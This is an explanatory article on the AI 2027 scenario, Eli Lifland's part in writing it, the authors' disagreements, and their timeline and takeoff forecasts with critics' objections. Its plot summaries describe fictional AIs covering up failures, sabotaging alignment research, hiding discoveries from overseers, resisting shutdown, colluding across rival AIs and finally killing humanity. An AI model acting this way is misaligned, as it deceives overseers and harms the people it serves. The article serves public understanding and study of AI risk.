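# Eli Lifland and the writing of AI 2027

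## The AI 2027 story and its two endings

*AI 2027* is a forecast of how artificial intelligence might develop, told as a story that advances one or a few months at a time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group; the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style; Thomas Larsen; the forecaster Eli Lifland; and Romeo Dean. In the story, an American company hands its research over to AI during 2027. The plot splits that October into one branch that ends with human extinction in 2030 and another in which humans keep control of AI, though only a very small number of people hold that control.

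### What the authors were trying to do

By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's Sam Altman was already talking about superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* because they thought hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Lifland gave much the same reason in August 2026 in *50*, an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. He said people talked about AI takeover without working through what one would look like. He also thought a story would reach readers whom an abstract argument would not.

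AI 2027 states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and adds that it is not a recommendation. The authors included dates and numbers so that people could check years later who had been right, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios. They worked forward from the present, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

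Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland says the team wrote what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would turn out to have the wrong goals and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in the rest knowing that any given detail was improbable. He recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals that the story's AI ends up with. The team also couldn't simply choose the most likely event at every step. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the odds of seeing it over two years are about even, but a writer who picks the most likely outcome month by month will never include it. Lifland suspects that the finished story has too few such shocks.

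The year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* was its authors' modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. In the post that launched the scenario, Kokotajlo called the team "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

### From coding agents to the Oversight Committee

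The story begins in mid-2025, when companies sell AI agents that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but often bungle the job. More specialised coding agents are already saving programmers hours or even days. AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds the largest datacenters in the world and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research.

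By early 2026, OpenBrain is using its model Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. AI 2027 calls this an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning a week of work with AI yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its ordinary pace, so even a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

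China, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, responds in mid-2026 by merging its companies' research into a collective under a fictional firm called DeepCent. At the end of the year, junior programmers struggle to find work and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. The authors were more confident in their forecast up to this point, since they could get most of it by extending existing trends. In 2027 AI starts to speed up its own development, and they thought that year's events could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than they wrote them.

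In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company keeps it in-house. In February China steals Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. From then on, anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to consider that China is only months behind.

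Agent-3 arrives in March. It is the story's superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still need computing power and someone still has to judge which ones are worth running. The takeoff, the period between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, starts here and lasts nine months in the race ending.

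Agent-3 also no longer has to think in written English, which had let researchers follow the reasoning of earlier models. The authors concede that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice bad goals much more easily, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 to the public. In September it builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human thinking speed, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

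Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain has set out the intended goals and rules in a document called the Spec, but it can't write them directly into a model or check whether the model has adopted them. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the graders can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. The training therefore strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 flatters people and covers up failures but doesn't plot against anyone. Agent-4 understands that its goals conflict with OpenBrain's and works against the company to pursue them. Its goals are roughly to continue its research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown.

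OpenBrain's monitoring turns up signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend, though each sign has an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but management hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials to run OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give away America's lead. At this point, readers of the website choose one of the two endings.

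### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it slightly and amends the Spec, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4's main job is to design its successor, Agent-5. It has not resolved its own competing drives, so it builds Agent-5 with a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

Filan questioned this step on AXRP, asking why an AI should manage alignment at the first attempt if humans find it so hard. Lifland granted that the harder alignment is for humans, the harder it probably is for an AI. He thought Agent-4 could still succeed, mainly because he guessed that it puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. Passing on goals that an AI already has may also be easier than giving it new ones. He argued that Agent-4 does not escape because a runaway model would have few chips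 to run on and would soon fall behind the AIs still inside the companies, while a model that stays can gain influence over the company and then the government.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 wins over the committee in November with useful work and reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses. By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5, most of them for hours a day. *AI 2027* deliberately gives Agent-5 no ability to persuade anyone of whatever it wants. It lobbies and trades favors as a human lobbyist would, but offers better advice. *AI 2027* identifies December, when Agent-5 reaches superintelligence, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

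In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but few of them mind because growth and tax revenue are so high and the government is so generous. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans the work and ordinary regulation does not apply. Human workers build the first factories under the AI's instructions. Robots from those factories help to build more, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Such an economy could double in about a year, while today's takes about twenty years.

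By 2029 the two arsenals alarm everyone, and the superintelligences on both sides propose a settlement. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want both nations to flourish. Inspectors verify the exchange, but both AIs are misaligned and have designed Consensus-1 around a compromise between their own goals. For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases and a generous income for people who no longer have real work. The robot economy spreads over the prairies and icecaps until humans are in its way. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

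Lifland said the superintelligence waits more than two years before killing humans because it loses almost nothing by waiting and the delay lets it first build an industrial base that can run without people, though he admitted that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. He is also less sure than the story suggests that a misaligned AI would kill all humans. He puts the chance below 50%, since it would give up so little by keeping them alive, and he recalled that many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. In his view, humans have lost control by the end of 2027 whether or not they survive.

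### The slowdown ending

The other branch begins with the same committee and the opposite result, 6–4 in favor of slowing down. Two members have changed sides.

OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory link between copies of Agent-4, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, giving it five times the expertise it had before. They question isolated copies of the model about its past research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the researchers conclude that it had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and was hiding the discovery, which it planned to use to align its successor to itself.

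The replacement, Safer-1, multiplies the pace of research by 20, down from Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned because its training is much the same. But it has to reason in English, and the company does not train those thoughts to look good, so anyone who reads them can see it plotting. The researchers then try many training methods and compare each resulting model's thoughts with the Spec. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. Safer-2 helps to oversee Safer-3, whose thoughts humans can't follow, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4.

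OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To make up for this, in November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Some of the people now in charge start to daydream about seizing power, since whoever controls a superintelligence could control everything else. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Partly to guard against a power grab, it lets every member read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI.

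The slowdown is brief. In December, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause but reach no agreement. In February 2028, Safer-3 lays out the options, including a compromise with China, and the President decides to race for victory. Both countries open special economic zones and start building robots, as they do in the other ending. Superintelligence arrives with Safer-4 in April 2028, four months later than in the race branch. The human researchers can't be certain that it is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests it passed. Some of the researchers beg for more time but do not get it.

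Safer-4 is aligned, but China's DeepCent-2 is not. In July, without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 offers Safer-4 a bargain. The American side will get most of the resources of space, DeepCent-2 will get the rest, and Safer-4 can do more or less as it likes with the Earth. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty drawn up as cover. Both governments sign the treaty and begin switching to chips that can run only a treaty-enforcing AI, again named Consensus-1. The mechanism is almost the same as in the race ending, but the outcome differs because Safer-4 is loyal to the people it works for.

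The American Vice President wins the November 2028 election. Poverty and many diseases disappear over the next few years, while the gap between the rich and everyone else grows enormously. Around 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup, which the AIs have planned for years, and then to elections. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but in practice answers to the United States.

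AI 2027 is less clear about who rules the United States. The Oversight Committee, a group of ten to twenty people not elected to the job, has held the real power since 2028. Kokotajlo and his coauthors describe two continuations, calling both plausible without choosing between them. In one, a split in the committee or a whistleblower gets Congress involved, and control then spreads more widely, perhaps back to the public. In the other, the members keep their power and could probably make it permanent.

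### Why there are two

The authors finished the race ending first and based it on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, from the same branching point, as their best guess at how humans might stay in control. On AXRP, Filan asked why a forecast should have a second ending that its authors thought less likely. Lifland gave two main reasons. The team wanted to work out what success would look like, assuming it happened, and which decisions would separate it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident of catastrophe than they were.

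Lifland said the authors tried for a while to write a happy ending that would still work if two or three months were too short a time to solve alignment. They could not make it believable, because a long slowdown needed the great powers to behave in ways the authors found unrealistic, given the race they had already described. The published ending therefore allows only a short delay, and the research happens to succeed within it. Lifland agreed with Filan that humanity gets luckier there than it should, and said all the authors would at least accept that nobody in the slowdown branch has reason to be very confident that things will go well.

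This makes the slowdown a poor guide to policy, and the authors tell readers not to use it as one. They think the committee is right to slow down, but they reject many of the other choices in both branches, describe the slowdown's technical assumptions as optimistic, and write that it "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for". In July 2026 the group published its own plan, which calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

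## Who wrote which parts, and where the authors disagreed

Eli Lifland came to the project from competitive forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to near-future events and are scored on the outcomes. When the scenario was published, he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a site formerly called INFER. A later AI Futures Project team page lists him as second. He, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere were the three main founders of the forecasting team Samotsvety, according to the EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. In September 2022 the team's members held the top four places on INFER's leaderboard, and one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine had lifted the team to fourth on another site, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. These scores come from questions that resolve within a few years at most, so they are weak evidence of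 skill at forecasting superintelligence.

Lifland had also worked on AI itself. He co-created TextAttack, a programming toolkit for robustness research that generates altered texts to trick language models into mistakes. He then worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, and co-founded Sage, the organisation behind AI Digest's interactive explainers. He got into AI forecasting mostly by reviewing other people's work, including Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and Tom Davidson's model of takeoff. On AXRP he recommended the same route to beginners.

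Among Lifland's co-authors, Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and published an AI scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in AI chips. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was a part-time volunteer.

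### From the first draft to publication

According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo promised in his 2021 scenario to write a sequel about 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel did not appear. Alexander writes that Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, and that work began that summer.

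Lifland gives an earlier start date. He said on AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Many of its features survived to the final version, although a lot changed and the prose got much better. Larsen joined about six months later, and another nine months of work followed. Alexander joined in October 2024, after the first draft was written, so he may have dated the project from the founding of the nonprofit. Lifland is the better witness to when the writing began, though he was speaking from memory about two years later.

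The team scrapped its draft and started over "many times", according to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, describes scenario-writing sessions that the two men had occasionally run for other people over the previous year or two. A roomful of people would spend a couple of hours writing down how they expected the next couple of decades of AI to go. Several ended up with shorter timelines because, after listing the advances they expected soon, they could not explain why superintelligence should take another 15 years after that. Kokotajlo took this as a sign that their vague expectations had been inconsistent. It could also be an effect of the format, since people writing a story have to keep coming up with the next event.

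AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the tabletop exercises, which were a different activity, as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people that simulates the development of AGI. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others.

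The designers chose April 2027 because it was the last point in the scenario that felt to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. They expected major governments to consider extreme moves after that. The exercises could therefore help them imagine how officials and companies might react to a superhuman coder, but did not test whether anyone would have one by then.

*AI 2027* gives the number of games the authors ran as approximately 25, while the AI Futures Project gives both "more than a dozen" and over 30. The number of people who commented on drafts also varies, from more than 100 to "hundreds". The pages may date from different stages of the project. The authors thank Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of predictions that AGI is near, among other reviewers. The draft therefore reached people with very different views, though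 the acknowledgment doesn't mean they agreed with it.

### The division of work

On AXRP, Lifland gave the fullest account of who did what. Kokotajlo had the overall vision and supplied much of the high-level narrative. He, Larsen and Lifland were the full-time writers, and all three worked on every part of the content, though they specialised towards the end. Larsen did much of the late drafting, with some help from Lifland, who was mostly busy with the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Dean, who worked part-time for most of the project, made the computing power and security forecasts and wrote or helped with the corresponding parts of the story. Alexander spent much less time on the project than any of them, but he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and Lifland thought he probably contributed a great deal to its success.

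The AI Futures Project gives much the same account. It credits Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean with the content and Alexander with the rewriting, and jokes that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours". It also names contributors Lifland left out. Jonas Vollmer, the group's chief operating officer, gave feedback and helped run the exercises. Three people from Lightcone Infrastructure designed and built the website, and David Abecassis contributed early ideas and wrote an alternative branch of the story.

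On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said he could not take credit for the forecast or even for "the lion's share of the writing", which is slightly at odds with his colleagues' statement that he rewrote the text. Both accounts are probably fair if he reworked the sentences of a story whose events and arguments others had already written down. The order of names on the title page doesn't resolve the question, since Alexander is second, after Kokotajlo, and Lifland is fourth, even though Lifland says he wrote the first draft.

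The bylines of the five research supplements published with the story are a more formal record of who wrote what. Lifland shares credit for *Timelines Forecast* (2025) with Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch, and for *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo alone signed the paper on AI goals. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, lists Dean as the only author of the compute and security forecasts. These credits fit Lifland's account. Larsen's name is on none of the five, as one might expect if he was drafting the story while the others finished the research.

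Nearly all of this evidence, including the bylines, comes from the authors themselves. It is largely consistent about who specialised in what, but it can't show who first thought of a given scene or whose objection changed it.

### Settling on a date

AI 2027 followed Kokotajlo's timeline. When the writing began, his median for AGI was 2027, while Lifland's was in the mid-2030s. By publication, Kokotajlo's had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to about 2031, as Lifland recalled on AXRP. The scenario kept its original date, partly because 2027 was still the modal year and partly because, as Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten, the date "would be annoying to change".

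The order in which the team worked helps explain the annoyance. Dean's compute forecast was mostly ready early, so its numbers went straight into the scenario and were easy to adjust later. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. By then, according to Lifland on AXRP, moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland's models therefore did not produce the date in the title, though the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones within 2027. Otherwise, he said, the two forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

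OpenBrain's large lead over its rivals also stayed in the story through inertia. In early 2024 OpenAI seemed to be leading, and the authors assumed the next few years would look similar. As publication approached, they could see the leading companies drawing closer together, but changing OpenBrain's lead would have affected the whole plot, so they left it alone. On AXRP Lifland said that a closer race now seemed more likely to him, and that the team could probably have foreseen it. He thought that in a closer race companies would have less time to keep a powerful model to themselves and might be more reckless, but power would be less likely to end up in one place.

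The authors also described the result differently. Kokotajlo, on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, called it the future that "seems most likely to us". Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about four futures in five being slower. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, at least on the date, because the single most likely year can come earlier than most of the other possibilities.

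FutureSearch, a co-author of the timelines paper, had a forecast even further from the story's. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz put FutureSearch's median for a superhuman coder at 2033, compared with Lifland's 2030 and Jurkovic's 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander listed his own conclusions on other matters, such as that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, and warned that the rest of the team might not endorse them.

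### Disagreements about what the AI would want

The authors also disagreed about what successful alignment would consist of. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) distinguished an AI that follows its written Spec from one that does what its developers intended. The difference matters only when the Spec conflicts with those intentions because it has a gap or a consequence that nobody foresaw.

Kokotajlo gave reasons to expect an AI to adopt the goals written in its Spec, and reasons to expect it to adopt the goals its developers intended. The Spec is more precise than the intentions of hundreds of employees, and it is unclear whose intentions would count. It is also closer to the training itself, in which other AI models use it to grade behavior. But even a thousand-page Spec will be vague in places, just as legal codes still need judges, and a capable AI should be able to work out what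 its developers meant. Both possibilities face the objection that graders may reward an AI for only seeming honest, as they do in the story.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in the behavior of an AI like Agent-3. Several goals can be prominent at once, so each author's estimates can add up to more than 100%.

| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
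|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Following the developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Earning reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, or generally useful aims such as power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo had argued that an aligned AI would follow the Spec, while he himself had favored intentions. The table only partly matches his account. Kokotajlo did think the Spec likelier than intentions, but Lifland gave them equal odds, and Larsen strongly preferred intentions. Lifland was more hopeful about both than either colleague.

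A proxy is something that correlates with reward during training but may not do so later. Kokotajlo illustrated this with an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese that was always somewhere in the top right of a maze. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. In the scenario, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its Spec, and heavier training then leaves Agent-4 with proxies and a drive for influence, so the story uses two rows of the table in succession. Kokotajlo wrote that the authors "had to make a specific choice" for the story and hoped the paper would convey how unsure they were.

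They had no comparable method for deciding whether the AI would be misaligned. This was the most consequential assumption in the plot, and its basis was thin, much thinner than the one for the dates. Lifland said on AXRP that they spent several sessions at a whiteboard, working out what goals the AI had at each point and why. The paper on goals was the closest they came to estimating the odds that alignment would succeed. When Filan asked how they had settled on misalignment, Lifland answered that it was probably the team's median view going in, and that such views are hard to change. He described himself as generally confused about the chances.

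The authors were less sure about extinction. Lifland put its probability below 50%, and many of his co-authors put it near 50%. He argued on AXRP that a misaligned AI could move people somewhere out of the way, such as Antarctica, using few resources, and he suggested two reasons it might do so. It might care about humans very slightly, which would be enough if moving them took so little. Or it might spare them as part of an acausal trade with aliens who care about humans. An acausal trade is a hypothetical bargain in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Lifland also considered a grimmer outcome, in which the AI finds human bodies a nuisance, kills people and then scans their brains.

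Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that with infinite time the authors would have portrayed a range of futures, but limited resources had restricted them to two. Neither shows a misaligned AI taking over and letting people live, although Lifland thinks that outcome is more likely than the extinction the team wrote.

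## Lifland's forecasts and the case for 2027

The supplements on computing power and AI goals shaped the plot of *AI 2027* more directly than Lifland's own two forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the authors didn't know what the story's AI would want, so they wrote out several hypotheses and used the most likely one. That list became the goals supplement. His timelines and takeoff forecasts came too late to change much beyond the spacing of the milestones.

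The scenario followed Kokotajlo's timeline. Lifland recalled that in 2024 Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, which companies had barely begun to train them for. He thought a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. Kokotajlo also knew of no benchmark that would still have room for improvement after 2027 if its trend continued. He has since said that the team would have rewritten the scenario if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. The model was therefore a loose check on a date the team had already chosen, since 2027 only had to remain plausible.

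### Extrapolating to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when a company would first have a superhuman coder. By their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The simpler model extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR recorded how long skilled people took to do a set of mostly software tasks, then calculated each AI's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeded 50% or 80% of the time. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though there were few data points for the faster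 rate. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of working time. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on a company's real work, but that it would have to be much longer on METR's tasks.

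The shape of the curve mattered even more. Lifland recalled on AXRP that he gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4 months. Ten doublings turn 15 minutes into 256 hours, which is roughly Jurkovic's month and a half of work. At a constant pace, they take 40 months. If each is 10% shorter than the last, they take 4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ 0.1, or about 26 months. Lifland's ten years requires about six more doublings, which add 25 months at the constant pace but less than seven on the accelerating curve. Because each doubling takes less time than the one before, infinitely many fit within 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, at which point the time horizon is infinite.

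Lifland argues for a curve that goes to infinity in finite time. An AI that beats the best human at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, because planning and correcting mistakes help with long tasks of every kind. He kept the weight on this kind of curve at 45% because he wasn't sure it had much empirical support and other people disagreed. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past just as well with a curve that goes to infinity in 2045. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on.

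Lifland and Jurkovic also added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release, and assumed progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research. They ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and Lifland's median was August 2027.

He put significantly more weight on the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI reaches roughly the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, and then adds time for whatever the test leaves out. At the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, about 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for unforeseen obstacles, plus smaller amounts for large codebases, parallel projects and specialised skills.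 FutureSearch's forecasters allowed 18 months for the feedback problem. Their median forecast from this model was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028.

Both groups then used their judgment to adjust for factors outside the models, Lifland moving his forecast to 2030 and FutureSearch moving its forecast to 2033. FutureSearch's reasons, given in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, were that governments might intervene and that companies might have setbacks or might not make a superhuman coder their first priority. So the models supported 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was three years later.

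### From coder to superintelligence

The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. For each later milestone, they estimated how many years the company's human researchers would need to reach it without AI help or more computing power for training. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier.

The first step is from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best scientists at choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be this good. Otherwise, they expected the step to take humans about four years without AI help. A superhuman coder multiplies the pace by 5, which would cut four years to a little under ten months. By the end of the step the multiplier has reached 25, which would cut four years to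 less than two months. Their simulation let the multiplier rise along the way and gave a median of 0.3 years, or nearly four months.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast median | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027, by assumption | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
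| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The story therefore reaches superintelligence four months before the forecast's median. The 80% interval ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

The figure of 19 years depends heavily on a few guesses. The forecast assumes that by the time an AI could match a median company researcher, the field would have accumulated the equivalent of ten years of research. Its guess is that humans would need another five to reach the superhuman researcher, for a total of 15, or 1.5 times as much. It defines the next gap as twice as large in doublings, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If the guess had been ten years instead of five, the same formula would have given 60 years.

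The multipliers are no more certain. Multiplying together a list of possible speedups gave one estimate of 417 for the superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high and relied instead on estimates of 26 and 24, both based on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes the human-only times as educated guesswork. Amdahl's law limits how much faster a whole process can go when only part of it speeds up. The forecast allows for this limit in its first step, where coding becomes about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments still take time to run. The objection about guesswork is harder to answer, and Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years were probably the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard even to know how to ask people about them.

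Lifland had another reason to expect a fast takeoff in a story set in 2027. If companies automate coding that soon, they will have needed relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress to do it, which suggests that the remaining steps won't need much either. This makes the story's two fast stages more consistent with each other, but it doesn't make an early superhuman coder more likely.

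### What the critics found

The most detailed critique of the timelines model came in 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through its code. Titotal objected mainly to the accelerating curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity in 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When a user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median moved only to 2035, and its most common date was still in 2026. Peter Johnson had already raised the same problem and argued that the acceleration largely determined the headline result.

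Lifland at first told Johnson that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results. He later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low, because someone starting there should think acceleration much less likely. In his revised version, dated May 2025, the chance of acceleration rose as the horizon lengthened. Titotal saw no more evidence for a delayed acceleration than for an immediate one. Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is much stronger for very long tasks.

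Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one went to infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Lifland conceded that his choice of function was "fairly arbitrary", though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He added that even without built-in acceleration, his revised model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. With acceleration, the two versions of the model gave roughly 25% to 40%. That is a reasonable defence of taking 2027 seriously, but it doesn't address the complaint that METR's data can't be used to choose between the curves, so the forecast still depends on Lifland's judgment about their shape.

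The original model also mishandled diminishing returns by assuming that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would keep improving twice as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. Lifland gave AXRP the extreme example of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times but would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limit. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because it compares AI with humans working at the same stage, when easy improvements are equally scarce for both.

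Fixing the error moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon model and 8 months later in benchmarks and gaps. Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring this and all the other changes in the May revision, but noted that Johnson didn't necessarily endorse them. Together the changes moved the medians to February 2029 and March 2030. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the pace halfway there should have been 1.87 times normal, but the code made it 3.06. Like the large error fixed in May, the bug had made the forecast too early, in this case shifting the median by about nine months.

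The mistaken graph was more embarrassing because far more people saw it than read the code. It showed time horizons climbing to a superhuman coder in 2027, and Alexander and Kokotajlo both shared versions of it as AI 2027's prediction. Titotal pointed out that the model hadn't produced the curve. In the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The version on the website also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland then plotted simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, agreed that the graph didn't represent them well, and apologised.

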